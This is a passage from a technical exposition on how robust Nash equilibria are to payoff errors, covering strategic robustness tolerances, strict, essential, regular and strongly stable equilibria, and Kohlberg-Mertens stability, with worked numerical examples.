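**Step 2: for every η > m\*, x\* fails to be an equilibrium in some game at distance η.** Take a feasible direction z of length 1 whose product with the payoff gradients at x\* is −m\*. Choose a vector y of size 1 with ⟨y, z⟩ = 1; with Euclidean length, y = z works. Add η⟨yᵢ, xᵢ − xᵢ\*⟩ to the payoff of each player i. This changes the gradients by ηy everywhere, so the distance between the games is η. In the altered game the product along z is η − m\*. If η > m\*, this is positive, so at least one player gains by moving along their own part of z. If z is only a limit of feasible rays, the product is still positive along a feasible ray close enough to z.

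Together, the two steps show that the tolerance is m\*. They also prove the theorem, since the equilibrium is robust by Step 1 if m\* is positive, and by Step 2 an arbitrarily small change destroys it if m\* is zero. In the version with cones, the inequality in Step 1 shows that the gradient can change by any vector of size up to m\* and remain in the polar cone, and Step 2 gives a slightly larger change that moves it outside. So m\* is also the distance from the gradient to the boundary of the polar cone.

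The change in Step 2 is linear in each player's action, like a constant subsidy or tax per unit. No steeper or more complicated change of the same size does more harm to the equilibrium. *On the geometry of sharp minima* (Domínguez Corella, 2026) proves a one-player counterpart for global optima. A minimum is sharp if, for some γ > 0, the function rises by at least γ per unit of distance from it. This holds exactly when the point remains the only minimum after adding any linear function with a slope below γ. The point then also remains the only minimum after adding any other function, however irregular, whose slope between any two points stays below γ.

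Boris Polyak introduced sharp minima in optimisation, and Mertikopoulos and Zhou carried the idea over to games. Their definition of a "sharp equilibrium" is essentially the condition in Theorem 1. They observed that such equilibria occur only at corners, and used the definition to study how quickly players learn. Lotidis and colleagues added the result that sharp equilibria are exactly the ones that survive small changes to the game.

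If the action set has flat sides, it is enough to check the edges that leave the corner. Every other feasible direction combines edge directions with nonnegative weights. Its payoff loss is the same combination of their losses, and its length is at most the same combination of their lengths, so its loss per unit of length is at least the smallest among the edges.

Suppose a player divides a budget of 1 between two projects that return 3 and 1 per unit, and may leave some of it unspent. The action set is a triangle, and the best choice is the corner (1, 0), where the whole budget goes to the first project. Moving along the edge toward (0, 0), where the player spends nothing, lowers the return by 3 per unit of length. Moving along the edge to (0, 1), where the whole budget goes to the second project, lowers it by 2 over a length of √2, or about 1.41 per unit, so the tolerance is about 1.41.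 An error of this size can reduce the first return to 2 and raise the second to 2, which leaves the player indifferent between the projects. If we measure the same error by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length, its size is 1, and the tolerance is also 1. A tolerance therefore means little unless the analyst states how the error is measured.

### Finite games: robust means strict

In a finite game, a player who uses a pure strategy can deviate only by shifting probability away from it. Let gₐ be the loss from switching entirely to another strategy a. If the player shifts probability wₐ to each alternative a, the expected payoff falls by Σₐ wₐgₐ. Every such shift lowers the payoff exactly when every gₐ is positive, which is the definition of a strict equilibrium.

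A player who mixes can shift probability between two strategies in the mixture without lowering their payoff, so an equilibrium with mixing is never robust. The strategically robust equilibria of a finite game are therefore exactly its strict equilibria. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove the key step, that strictness in a finite game is equivalent to a negative product with every feasible direction.

The tolerance follows from the same calculation. If we measure gradients by their largest entry, gradient distance equals payoff distance in a finite game. The matching length of a move is twice the probability shifted, since the same amount is subtracted from one strategy and added to another. Let g be the smallest loss from any pure deviation by any player. Shifting probability w to that deviation lowers the player's payoff by wg and has length 2w, so the tolerance is g/2.

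A direct argument also works without geometry. If neither the equilibrium payoff nor the payoff from a deviation changes by more than g/2, the gap between them shrinks by at most g, so the deviation is still not profitable. With any larger bound, the deviation could become profitable.

| Equilibrium of the coordination game | Smallest loss g | Tolerance | A change of exactly that size that removes the gap |
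|---|---|---|---|
| (T,L) | 3 | 3/2 | player 1 gets 1.5 at both (T,L) and (B,L) |
| (B,R) | 1 | 1/2 | player 1 gets 0.5 at both (B,R) and (T,R) |
| mixed | 0 | not robust | none needed |

If an analyst knows that each payoff is within 0.8 of its true value, (T,L) must be an equilibrium of the true game. (B,R) is also an equilibrium of that game unless the errors make a deviation from it profitable, which the analyst cannot rule out.

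An equilibrium with large payoffs can have a small tolerance. When each player received an extra 5 depending on the other's choice, the payoffs at (B,R) rose to 6 each, twice those at (T,L). But a player who deviates from (B,R) still loses only 1, so the tolerance of (B,R) remains 1/2, compared with 3/2 for (T,L).

Pure equilibria can also fail the test. At (b, β) in Nash's sixth example, each player gets 0 whether they stay or switch alone, so g = 0. This is the finite version of a corner where the gradient lies on the boundary of the polar cone.

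Testing a pure equilibrium requires only part of the payoff table. For (T,L), the test uses player 1's payoffs in column L and player 2's payoffs in row T, which are four of the eight numbers. In a game with 50 strategies per player, it uses only 100 of the 5,000 payoffs, drawn from 99 of the 2,500 strategy pairs. An analyst who estimates payoffs by simulation can therefore concentrate on those pairs after finding a candidate equilibrium, and should simulate the equilibrium pair most often because every comparison uses one of its payoffs.

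The rule of g/2 assumes the same error bound for every payoff. With unequal bounds, the equilibrium survives if, for each deviation, the error bounds on the equilibrium payoff and the deviation payoff add up to no more than the loss from deviating. If player 1's payoff at (T,L) is accurate to within 0.1, the estimate at (B,L) can be off by as much as 2.9 without making B better than T.

The maximum pairwise difference compares only the gains from deviating, so errors that shift both payoffs equally don't affect it. Under this measure, the tolerance is the full g, which is 3 for (T,L) and 1 for (B,R).

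### A corner with zero slope

In continuous games, strictness does not guarantee that the same equilibrium survives. Lotidis and colleagues give an example, which they use mainly to compare learning algorithms, of a single player who picks x between 0 and 1 and earns −(3/4)x^(4/3). The only best choice is x = 0, so this optimum is strict. It lies at an end of the interval, but the slope of the payoff, −x^(1/3), is zero there.

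Adding a small subsidy e·x changes the slope to e − x^(1/3). The slope is now positive at 0, and the optimum moves to x = e³. The gradient distance between the two games is e, so an arbitrarily small change can stop 0 from being an equilibrium. A tax −e·x would leave the player at 0, but a robust equilibrium must survive every small change, so 0 is not robust.

Two other payoffs with the same strict optimum help to show what matters.

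| Payoff on [0, 1] | Slope at 0 | Optimum after adding 0.1x | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x | −1 | 0 | yes, with tolerance 1 |
| −(3/4)x^(4/3) | 0 | 0.001 | no |
| −x²/2 | 0 | 0.1 | no |

The optimum of −(3/4)x^(4/3) barely moves, because the function steepens very quickly as x increases from 0. With e = 0.1, a player loses only e⁴/4, or 0.000025, by staying at 0. For someone who needs only a good forecast of x, this optimum is as good as a robust one. The test in Theorem 1, however, depends only on whether the optimum moves at all.

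### Local and global robustness

The equilibria in Theorem 1 are local. If payoffs are not concave, an equilibrium can pass the test with a large tolerance and still stop being a global equilibrium after an arbitrarily small change.

Suppose a single player picks x between 0 and 1 and earns (2x − 1)². The payoff is 1 at both ends and falls to 0 in the middle, so x = 0 and x = 1 are both globally optimal. The slope at 0 is −4, so 0 is locally robust with tolerance 4. Adding δx to the payoff, for any δ > 0 however small, leaves the payoff at 0 unchanged but raises the payoff at 1 to 1 + δ, so 0 is no longer a global optimum.

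The original equilibrium remains a local equilibrium as long as δ < 4. Moving from 0 to x now changes the player's payoff by 4x² − (4 − δ)x, which is negative for 0 < x < 1 − δ/4. With δ = 0.01, the player gains only by moving beyond 0.9975, and gains at most 0.01. A player who adjusts x in small steps will therefore stay at 0, while one who compares all the options will switch to 1.

Global survival has a separate tolerance, the global tolerance, which is the smallest ratio of loss to length over every player's possible deviations, long or short. A gradient distance of η changes the gain from a deviation of length h by at most ηh, so a deviation that loses at least γh in the original game is still unprofitable when η < γ. If η exceeds the global tolerance, a linear change like the one in Step 2 makes the deviation with the smallest ratio profitable. In a one-player game, this is Domínguez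 Corella's result on sharp minima with the payoff's sign reversed.

For the payoff (2x − 1)², the global tolerance of x = 0 is zero, because moving to 1 leaves the payoff unchanged. With the payoff (2x − 1)² − x/2, moving from 0 to x lowers the payoff by 4.5 − 4x per unit of length. This loss approaches 4.5 per unit for very short moves, so the local tolerance is 4.5. It is only 0.5 per unit for the longest move, to x = 1, so the global tolerance is 0.5. Adding 0.6x to the payoff therefore makes 1 a better choice than 0, although 0 remains locally robust.

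The two tolerances are equal if each player's payoff in the original game is concave in the player's own action. A concave function never rises above its tangent line. If player i deviates by zᵢ while the others stay put, then

uᵢ(xᵢ\* + zᵢ; x₋ᵢ\*) − uᵢ(x\*) ≤ ⟨vᵢ(x\*), zᵢ⟩ ≤ −m\*‖zᵢ‖.

Long deviations therefore lower the deviating player's payoff by at least m\* per unit of length, just as short ones do. In a game at distance η, the gain from the same deviation is at most −(m\* − η)‖zᵢ‖, which is negative when η < m\*. So x\* is a global equilibrium of every game at distance less than m\*.

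This argument requires only the original game to be concave, because the bound on gradients controls the altered payoffs even if they are not concave. In the producers' game with capacities of 2, for instance, an error could make a firm's profit non-concave, but (2, 2) remains a global equilibrium as long as no gradient changes by 3 or more.

Finite games with mixed strategies are free of this problem because their payoffs are concave, so the rule of g/2 covers every deviation.

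### When no equilibrium is robust

Many games have no strategically robust equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. One of them always wants to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium and hence no robust one. The producers' game with capacities of 5 has none either, because its only equilibrium is in the interior. So if every equilibrium found in a game fails the test, that does not mean the analyst has missed one.

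To estimate how common this is, suppose every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. According to *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019), Arratia and colleagues and later Rinott and Scarsini proved that the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players grows. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) notes that the same limit applies if the number of actions grows instead. Ties have probability zero with continuous payoffs, so every pure equilibrium is strict. A Poisson variable with mean 1 is zero with probability 1/e, so about 37 percent of large random games have no strategically robust equilibrium.

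Ties make robust equilibria much rarer. Suppose each player has two strategies, and a player's payoffs from them are equal with probability 0.1. A pure profile is a strict equilibrium only if every player would lose by switching, and each player would lose with probability 0.45. With 20 players there are 2²⁰ pure profiles, so the expected number of strict equilibria is (2 × 0.45)²⁰, or about 0.12. The expected number of all pure equilibria, including non-strict ones, is (2 × 0.55)²⁰, or about 6.7. A modeller who rounds payoffs to a coarse scale creates ties, and may find several pure equilibria, none of them robust.

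Lotidis and colleagues are more optimistic about some games that arise in applications, which have more structure than random payoff tables. They remark that in several important classes, all but a measure-zero set of instances have robust equilibria, so an instance drawn at random from a continuous distribution has one with probability 1. Their examples are certain routing games with increasing costs, Markov potential games, and Cournot competition in which firms have little or no power over the price. They cite earlier work on each class but give no proof, and the claim is stronger for some classes than for others.

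The claim about routing is easy to support if there are finitely many drivers and each takes a single route. Such games have a potential, a function that changes by exactly as much as the cost of any driver who switches route. At its minimum, no driver can lower their cost by switching. A driver is indifferent between two routes only if two different sums of road costs are equal, and almost any small change to the costs makes them unequal.

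Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads. Road A costs a driver 1 alone and 3 if shared, while road B costs 2 alone and 4 if shared. In equilibrium the drivers take different roads. Switching would raise the cost by 3 for the driver on A and by 1 for the driver on B, so the equilibrium is strict with tolerance 1/2. If using B alone cost exactly 3, the same as sharing A, the driver on B would be indifferent and no equilibrium would be strict. This requires the two costs to be exactly equal.

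In a Markov potential game, players act repeatedly in an environment whose state changes, and a potential tracks the effect of each player's changes of policy. The claim needs qualifying here because a policy prescribes an action for every state. If play never reaches some state, a player can change the action prescribed there without affecting payoffs, so the equilibrium is not robust. This problem does not arise if every state has a positive probability of occurring, but many models have a fixed starting point and deterministic moves.

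Whether a Cournot equilibrium is robust depends on how limited the firms' power over the price is. Mertikopoulos and Zhou give each firm a coefficient that measures how strongly its output lowers the price. Suppose both firms have the same coefficient b, so that the price is 10 − b(x₁ + x₂), and each has a unit cost of 1 and a capacity of 5. At (5, 5) each gradient is 9 − 15b. With b = 0 the firms cannot affect the price, and the tolerance is 9. With b = 0.5 it is 1.5. Once b exceeds 0.6, each firm produces 3/b, which is less than its capacity, and the game has no robust equilibrium.

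Even a very small coefficient leaves some exceptions. Suppose a single firm has a capacity of 5 and faces a price of 10 − 0.05x. If its unit cost is between 9.5 and 10, it produces a positive amount below its capacity. At a cost of 9.8, for example, it produces 2 units. This interval of costs has positive measure. The remark is therefore literally true when firms have no power over the price, but when they have a little, it holds only if "limited" excludes firms whose profit margins are thin enough for that power to matter.

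### The test in order

1. Confirm that the profile is an equilibrium, and fix the units and the measure of size. For a finite game, measure gradients by their largest entry, so that the tolerance is a bound on payoff errors.
2. In a finite game, stop if any player mixes, because the equilibrium is not robust. Otherwise compute the loss from every pure deviation and take the smallest, g. If g is zero, the equilibrium is not robust. If g is positive, its tolerance is g/2, and you can go straight to step 6.
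3. In a continuous game, check whether any player's tangent cone contains a complete line. It does if the player is in the interior, partway along an edge or on a smoothly curved boundary. If so, the equilibrium is not robust.
4. Compute how fast each player's payoff falls per unit of length in every feasible direction. If the action set has flat sides, the edges leaving the corner are enough. The smallest rate over all players is the tolerance, and if it is zero, the equilibrium is not robust.
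5. If some player's payoff is not concave in that player's own action, divide the loss from each deviation by its length, including long deviations. The smallest ratio is the tolerance for remaining a global equilibrium.
6. Compare the tolerance with a bound on the errors in the model. In a finite game this is a bound on payoff errors, and in a continuous game it must be a bound on slope errors. If the bound is below the tolerance, the same profile is an equilibrium of the true game. If it is above, the profile may still be an equilibrium, but the test no longer guarantees it.

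## Testing whether some equilibrium stays close by

Matching pennies has no strategically robust equilibrium, but an analyst may not need one. If a small error in the payoffs shifts the players' probabilities only slightly, a forecast based on the game as written is still nearly right. Wu and Jiang's essential equilibria are meant for this case.

An equilibrium x\* is essential if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every game within payoff distance δ has an equilibrium within ε of x\*. Here ε is the movement the analyst will put up with, and δ is the payoff error that guarantees it. In a finite game, strategic robustness differs only in the order of the first two phrases:

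- essential: for every ε there is a δ such that every game within δ has an equilibrium within ε of x\*;
- strategically robust: there is a δ such that for every ε, every game within δ has an equilibrium within ε of x\*.

In the second line, a single δ must work for every ε. Each game within δ then has equilibria arbitrarily close to x\*. Since a limit of equilibria of a game is also an equilibrium of that game, x\* is an equilibrium of every game within δ. So every strategically robust equilibrium of a finite game is essential, but some essential equilibria are not strategically robust.

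### Two equilibria that move

In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Now raise player 1's payoff when both show heads from 1 to 1 + h. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 earns (2 + h)q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, and these are equal when

q = 2/(4 + h).

With h = 0.1, q falls from 0.5 to about 0.488. Player 1's mix stays at 0.5 because player 2's payoffs have not changed. The old profile is not an equilibrium for any nonzero h, so it is not strategically robust.

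To show that the equilibrium is essential, we have to consider every small change in the payoffs at once. Let A be player 1's gain from showing heads instead of tails when player 2 shows heads, and B the gain from showing tails instead of heads when player 2 shows tails. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2 shows heads with probability q = B/(A + B). Both gains are 2 in the original game, and if each payoff changes by at most τ, both stay between 2 − 2τ and 2 + 2τ. So q stays within τ/2 of one half, and the same holds for player 1's probability of showing heads. An analyst who wants both probabilities to within 0.01 therefore needs payoffs accurate to within 0.02.

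The second example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose outputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The price is 1 − x₁ − x₂ and neither firm has costs, so each produces 1/3. If firm 1 turns out to have a unit cost of c, the gradients are zero when 1 − c − 2x₁ − x₂ = 0 and 1 − x₁ − 2x₂ = 0, which gives

x₁ = (1 − 2c)/3 and x₂ = (1 + c)/3.

With c = 0.03, firm 1 produces about 0.313 and firm 2 about 0.343. The equilibrium again moves for every nonzero c, but only a little.

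Other payoff errors of the same size can move outputs further. A firm whose output is d away from its best reply loses d² in profit. If no payoff is off by more than τ, a firm at an equilibrium of the altered game loses at most 2τ by the original payoffs, so its output is within √(2τ) of its original best reply. Together, the two firms' conditions put each output within 2√(2τ) of 1/3. This bound goes to zero with τ, so the equilibrium is essential, but the bound shrinks slowly. With τ = 0.0001, which is less than a thousandth of each firm's profit, it guarantees only that outputs are within about 0.028 of 1/3, or more than 8 percent. Knowing that an equilibrium is essential is therefore of little practical use until someone has worked out which δ is small enough for a given ε.

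This argument assumes that the altered game has an equilibrium. A finite game always has one if players can use mixed strategies, but a continuous game can lose its only equilibrium when a small error makes a payoff non-concave. Carbonell-Nicolau therefore defines essential equilibria relative to a class of games and considers only changes that keep the game in that class.

### Why almost every finite game passes

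Wu and Jiang proved that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium is essential. By contrast, about 37 percent of large random games have no strategically robust equilibrium.

The proof starts from the upper semicontinuity of equilibria. Consider a sequence of games whose payoffs approach those of a game G, with one equilibrium chosen from each. If these equilibria approach some profile, that profile is an equilibrium of G, because the inequalities that define an equilibrium are weak and so still hold in the limit. Every equilibrium of a game near G therefore lies close to some equilibrium of G. When G has several equilibria, one of them may still have no equilibrium of the nearby game close to it. When G has only one, all equilibria of the nearby game must lie close to it, so a unique equilibrium of a finite game is always essential.

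For games with several equilibria, we cover the set of strategy profiles with finitely many small closed balls. For each ball, the games that have an equilibrium in it form a closed set, by upper semicontinuity. If G lies in the interior of this set, every game close enough to G also has an equilibrium in the ball. This can fail for a game in the set only if the game lies on the set's boundary, and because the set is closed, its boundary contains no open region of games. We then repeat this with balls half the size, a quarter the size, and so on. A game that avoids all the boundaries has only essential equilibria.

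The exceptions therefore form a countable union of closed sets, none of which contains an open region. This is "almost all" in a topological sense, but in general such a union can still have positive probability. For finite games, Harsanyi's 1973 results on regular equilibria, described below, show that the exceptions have measure zero, so payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1.

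Still, exceptions are easy to write down. In *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, Viossat (2009) gives the following game, which we first consider with ε = 0.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **M** | −1, −1 | ε, ε | −1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

There are exactly three equilibria, (T,L), (M,M) and (B,R). If ε is −0.001 instead, player 1 does better with B than with M against column M, so (M,M) disappears, leaving no equilibrium nearby. If ε is 0.001, there are four equilibria. The same small cut to the payoffs at (T,L) removes that equilibrium too, so only (B,R), which is strict, is essential. The other two are isolated points, and they are inessential because a strategy in use ties with an unused one.

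### Strongly stable equilibria

Even when an equilibrium is essential, a nearby game may have many equilibria close to it. *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* (Kojima, Okada and Shindoh, 1985) defines a condition that rules this out. An equilibrium is strongly stable if every game close enough to the original game has exactly one equilibrium near the original one, and this equilibrium varies continuously with the payoffs.

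Viossat describes a three-player game, adapted from earlier work and supplied by Eilon Solan, in which an equilibrium is essential but not strongly stable. Everyone plays their first strategy in this equilibrium, which is essential because it is the game's only one. If one of player 3's payoffs is lowered by 0.01, player 1 can play the second strategy in equilibrium with any probability up to about 0.0099. The game then has a continuum of equilibria, all close to the old one, so the old one is not strongly stable. This cannot happen with two players, since every game near a two-player game with a unique equilibrium also has a unique equilibrium.

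There is a test that needs only the original game. For each player i, choose one strategy r that the player uses in equilibrium. For each other strategy a, write down the equation

xᵢ(a) · [uᵢ(a; x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(r; x₋ᵢ)] = 0,

where xᵢ(a) is the probability of a. Either the player never uses a, or a earns the same as r. Since each player's probabilities sum to 1, there are as many equations as unknowns. The equilibrium is regular if the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the left-hand sides with respect to the unknown probabilities, has a nonzero determinant.

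In matching pennies, let p and q be the two players' probabilities of heads and use tails as r. The equations are p(4q − 2) = 0 and q(2 − 4p) = 0. At p = q = 1/2, the Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Its determinant is 4, so the equilibrium is regular. In Nash's sixth example, both players get 1 at (a, α) and 0 otherwise. If p and q are now the probabilities of a and α, both left-hand sides are pq. At the equilibrium (b, β), p = q = 0 and every derivative is zero, so the equilibrium fails the test. At a strict equilibrium, the determinant is, up to sign, the product of the losses from all pure deviations. These losses are all positive, so strict equilibria always pass. For (T,L) in the coordination game, the product is 3 × 3 = 9.

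Doraszelski and Escobar (2008), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, show why regular equilibria are strongly stable. By the implicit function theorem, a nonzero determinant means that the equations of a nearby game have exactly one solution near the old one, and that this solution varies smoothly with the payoffs. The solution is an equilibrium only if no unused strategy is better than the ones in use. A nonzero determinant also implies that every unused strategy was strictly worse in the original game, so it stays worse after a small change in payoffs.

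The condition of Kojima and colleagues is both necessary and sufficient, so it also settles cases where an unused strategy ties with those in use. They rewrite the conditions for optimal choice as a piecewise smooth system of equations, with kinks at such ties, and require its Jacobian to be nonsingular in a suitable local sense. Their three-player example has two equilibria with such ties, and only one is strongly stable. A zero determinant in the simpler test therefore doesn't prove instability, and the equilibrium needs further checking. According to Viossat, all equilibria of a two-player game are strongly stable exactly when no equilibrium leaves a best reply unused.

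*Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games*, a 1981 article by Jansen, proves that the two-player games with only regular equilibria form an open and dense set. This makes the shortcut useful for estimated games, because if the estimated game has only regular equilibria and the errors are small enough, the true game also has only regular equilibria.

A regular equilibrium need not be strategically robust. The equilibrium of matching pennies is regular, but almost any payoff error moves it. Eric van Damme wrote, in a passage that *Regular Potential Games* (2017) quotes, that regular equilibria "possess all the robustness properties that one can reasonably expect equilibria to possess". Whether it is reasonable to expect strategic robustness as well depends on whether the players can be relied on to find the new mixed equilibrium.

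Doraszelski and Escobar needed these results for games that go on indefinitely and pass through different states, where researchers often estimate the payoffs from data. They prove that in almost all such games, every equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state is regular. One of their examples has two firms in a market that can support only one. Suppose a firm earns nothing while its rival stays, earns 1 per period once it is alone, and receives a scrap value of 5 if it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, each firm leaves with probability 0.111 per period in the symmetric equilibrium. If the true scrap value is 5.1, the probability is 0.116.

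For smooth continuous games, the corresponding matrix contains the derivatives of the payoff gradients, as it did for the producers' game. The Cournot duopoly has the same matrix, so it also keeps a single equilibrium nearby after a small smooth change. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All'* (2020) gives a similar result for zero-sum games, where any amount added to one player's payoff is subtracted from the other's.

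When players face constraints, an error may shift a capacity limit as well as a payoff. Diao, Dai and Zhang (2024), in *Stability for Nash Equilibrium Problems*, characterise when a solution of the first-order conditions stays locally unique and moves at most in proportion to the change. They also prove that stability against linear changes to the payoffs and shifts in the constraint limits implies stability against more general smooth changes, so an analyst need only test the simpler ones.

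### Infinite action sets

The argument for finite games rests on a general theorem by Fort (1951), which researchers have also applied to games with infinitely many actions. They need a complete class of games, meaning one with no missing limits, in which equilibria always exist and limits of equilibria are equilibria. Without completeness, a claim about "all but a countable union of thin sets" can be empty, because such a union may cover the whole class. The rational numbers, for example, are a countable union of single points.

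Yu's 1999 article *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* proved that typical games have only essential equilibria if the action sets are compact and convex and each payoff is concave in the player's own action. Payoffs need not be continuous, but their sum must be upper semicontinuous (it may jump up at a point but not down), and no player's payoff may jump up at a point as the others' actions vary. Yu measures the distance between games by the sum of the players' largest payoff changes, as Carbonell-Nicolau does.

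Carbonell-Nicolau's 2010 result keeps the condition on the sum of payoffs but replaces concavity with quasiconcavity, which means that a player's payoff never falls and then rises again as that player's own action moves along a line. It also replaces Yu's last condition with the requirement that, roughly, a player can always secure almost the current payoff when the others' actions shift slightly. A stronger version of this requirement gives the same conclusion for mixed strategies.

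*Further results on essential Nash equilibria in normal-form games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2015) uses the same distance on a larger class of games. The class contains all continuous quasiconcave games on compact convex action sets, and some discontinuous games that earlier results did not cover. It also contains games without an equilibrium, for which it is trivially true that every equilibrium is essential. One example is the game in which a single player earns x for any x below 1 but 0 at x = 1.

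In *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean show that typical potential games have an essential equilibrium in pure strategies.

Measuring errors in the action sets requires a different distance. Yu compared action sets by how far a point of one can be from the other, which works for continuous payoffs. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl (2018) point out in *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs* that this can fail when payoffs are discontinuous. For example, a player might pick a number from 0 to 1 and earn 1 for picking exactly 1 and nothing otherwise. Cutting the range to 0.999 changes the action set by only 0.001 in Yu's distance, but it removes the only action that earns anything.

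Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl instead pair each action in one game with an action in the other, continuously and in a way that keeps convex sets convex. Two games are close if some pairing matches every action with a nearby one and changes no payoff much. The shortened game is then far from the original, unless the payoff at its new endpoint is close to 1. However, the space of games is no longer complete, because ever shorter intervals approach a single point, which no continuous pairing can match with an interval. Their proof that games with only essential equilibria are dense therefore covers only complete parts of the space, and only games that meet conditions like those of 2010.

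These theorems show that inessential equilibria are exceptional, but applied models are seldom random draws, so an analyst still has to check each particular game with a calculation like the one for the duopoly.

### Are there equilibria the analyst has missed?

An essential equilibrium of the estimated game has a counterpart in the true one. The analyst may also want to know whether every equilibrium of the true game is close to an equilibrium of the estimated game. Upper semicontinuity guarantees this for small enough errors, but doesn't specify how small. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2018) quantifies this for two-player games. It calls a game (ε, Δ) perturbation stable if, whenever no payoff changes by more than ε, every equilibrium of the altered game is within Δ of some equilibrium of the original. Distance is the largest amount of probability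 that either player must shift between strategies to get from one equilibrium to the other.

They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on the original game alone, namely that every well-supported 2ε-equilibrium is within Δ of an exact equilibrium. In a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium, each pure strategy in use earns within 2ε of the best available payoff. One direction of the proof uses the familiar fact that changing two payoffs by at most ε each changes their difference by at most 2ε. For the other direction, let v be the best payoff available to a player. The strategies in use earn between v − 2ε and v, so changing their payoffs by at most ε makes them all earn v − ε. Lowering the payoffs of unused strategies by up to ε brings them to v − ε or less. The profile is then an exact equilibrium of a game within ε of the original.

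For example, suppose the payoffs in the coordination game are off by at most τ, with τ below 1/2. Player 1 earns 3q from T and 1 − q from B, so player 1 can mix in a well-supported 2τ-equilibrium only if |4q − 1| ≤ 2τ, which puts q within τ/2 of 1/4. The same applies to player 2. The only other well-supported 2τ-equilibria are (T,L) and (B,R). So if every payoff is accurate to within 0.1, each equilibrium of the true game is (T,L), (B,R) or a mixture in which T and L each have probability within 0.05 of 1/4.

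Using ordinary approximate equilibria would make the test too pessimistic. If one strategy is always worse than another by 0.1, a player can use it a tenth of the time and lose only 0.01 on average. Yet if every payoff changes by less than 0.05, the resulting game has no equilibrium in which the player uses that strategy.

A game can meet Balcan and Braverman's condition and still have inessential equilibria, as one of their examples shows. Two players each choose to stay home, for a payoff of 1/2, or to go to one of several meeting places, for a payoff of 1 if the other is there and 0 if not. In one equilibrium, both players go to each of the same two places with probability 1/2. If the payoff from staying home rises to 0.51, the game has no equilibrium near this one. In a nearby equilibrium, the players would still use both places, so going to either would have to earn at least 0.51. The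 other player would then have to visit each with probability at least 0.51, which is impossible. Balcan and Braverman's condition still holds because it requires only that no new equilibria appear far from the original ones, not that the original ones survive.

They were mainly interested in computation. In perturbation-stable games without too many equilibria, their algorithm searches for an approximate equilibrium among mixtures of relatively few strategies. The one it finds is close to a true equilibrium, even if the algorithm's input is a slightly inaccurate copy of the game.

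### When no single equilibrium will do

In Nash's fourth example, where players cannot affect their own payoffs, no single equilibrium is essential. The same can happen in games where a player's choice matters only if another player acts against their own wishes.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **In** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 always prefers Out, and player 2 is then indifferent, so Out with any mixture of L and R is an equilibrium. Raising player 2's payoff at (Out, L) to 1.001 makes (Out, L) the only equilibrium, and lowering it to 0.999 makes (Out, R) the only one. The equilibrium in which player 2 mixes evenly is half a unit of probability away from both, however small the change. Each of (Out, L) and (Out, R) is also far from the equilibrium that remains after one of the two changes, so no equilibrium of this game is essential.

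The pair {(Out, L), (Out, R)} is more robust. As long as every payoff changes by less than 1/2, player 1 still prefers Out, and at least one of L and R is a best reply to it. Every such game therefore has at least one member of the pair as an equilibrium. An analyst can confidently predict that player 1 stays out and that the payoffs will be close to 2 and 1, but not which action player 2 chooses.

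Kohlberg and Mertens built their theory on sets like this one, including hyperstable sets, which must also withstand payoff changes in every equivalent game. Pahl and Pimienta (2024) prove in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* that, in typical two-player games played in stages, a component of equilibria withstands such changes exactly when its index, an integer assigned to it, is not zero.

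## Testing for Kohlberg-Mertens stability

In the last game of the previous section, player 1 stays out, which leaves player 2 indifferent between L and R. The pair {(Out, L), (Out, R)} withstands every small payoff error, but (Out, L) is more convincing than (Out, R). L gives player 2 the same payoff as R if player 1 stays out and a higher payoff if player 1 comes in, so player 2 would choose L given any doubt that player 1 will stay out. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a theory that selects sets of equilibria and also takes such arguments into account.

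### The requirements of 1986

Earlier refinements of Nash equilibrium each captured one line of reasoning. As Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, describe it, Kohlberg and Mertens instead listed the properties that a solution should have and looked for a definition that delivers them. The main ones were:

- Existence: every finite game has a solution.
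- Connectedness: a solution is all in one piece. In typical games played in stages, all its equilibria then lead to the same outcome.
- Backward induction: if the game has stages, the solution contains an equilibrium in which players would act sensibly at every stage, including stages that play never reaches.
- Invariance: equivalent games have the same solutions.
- Admissibility: no equilibrium in a solution uses a weakly dominated strategy.
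- Iterated dominance: if we delete a weakly dominated strategy, the old solution contains a solution of the smaller game.

No rule that always selects a single equilibrium can meet all of these requirements. Kohlberg and Mertens gave two arguments for this, which Hillas and Kohlberg restate in their handbook chapter *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. The shorter argument shows that admissibility conflicts with iterated dominance.

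| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T is always better for player 1 than M or B. If we delete B, player 2 does equally well with L and R against T but better with R against M, so (T,R) is the only admissible equilibrium. If we delete M instead, the same reasoning leaves only (T,L), so no single equilibrium is admissible in both reduced games.

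The other argument shows that invariance conflicts with backward induction. Player 1 can take 1 from player 2 and leave, or play matching pennies for stakes of 2, winning if the coins match.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
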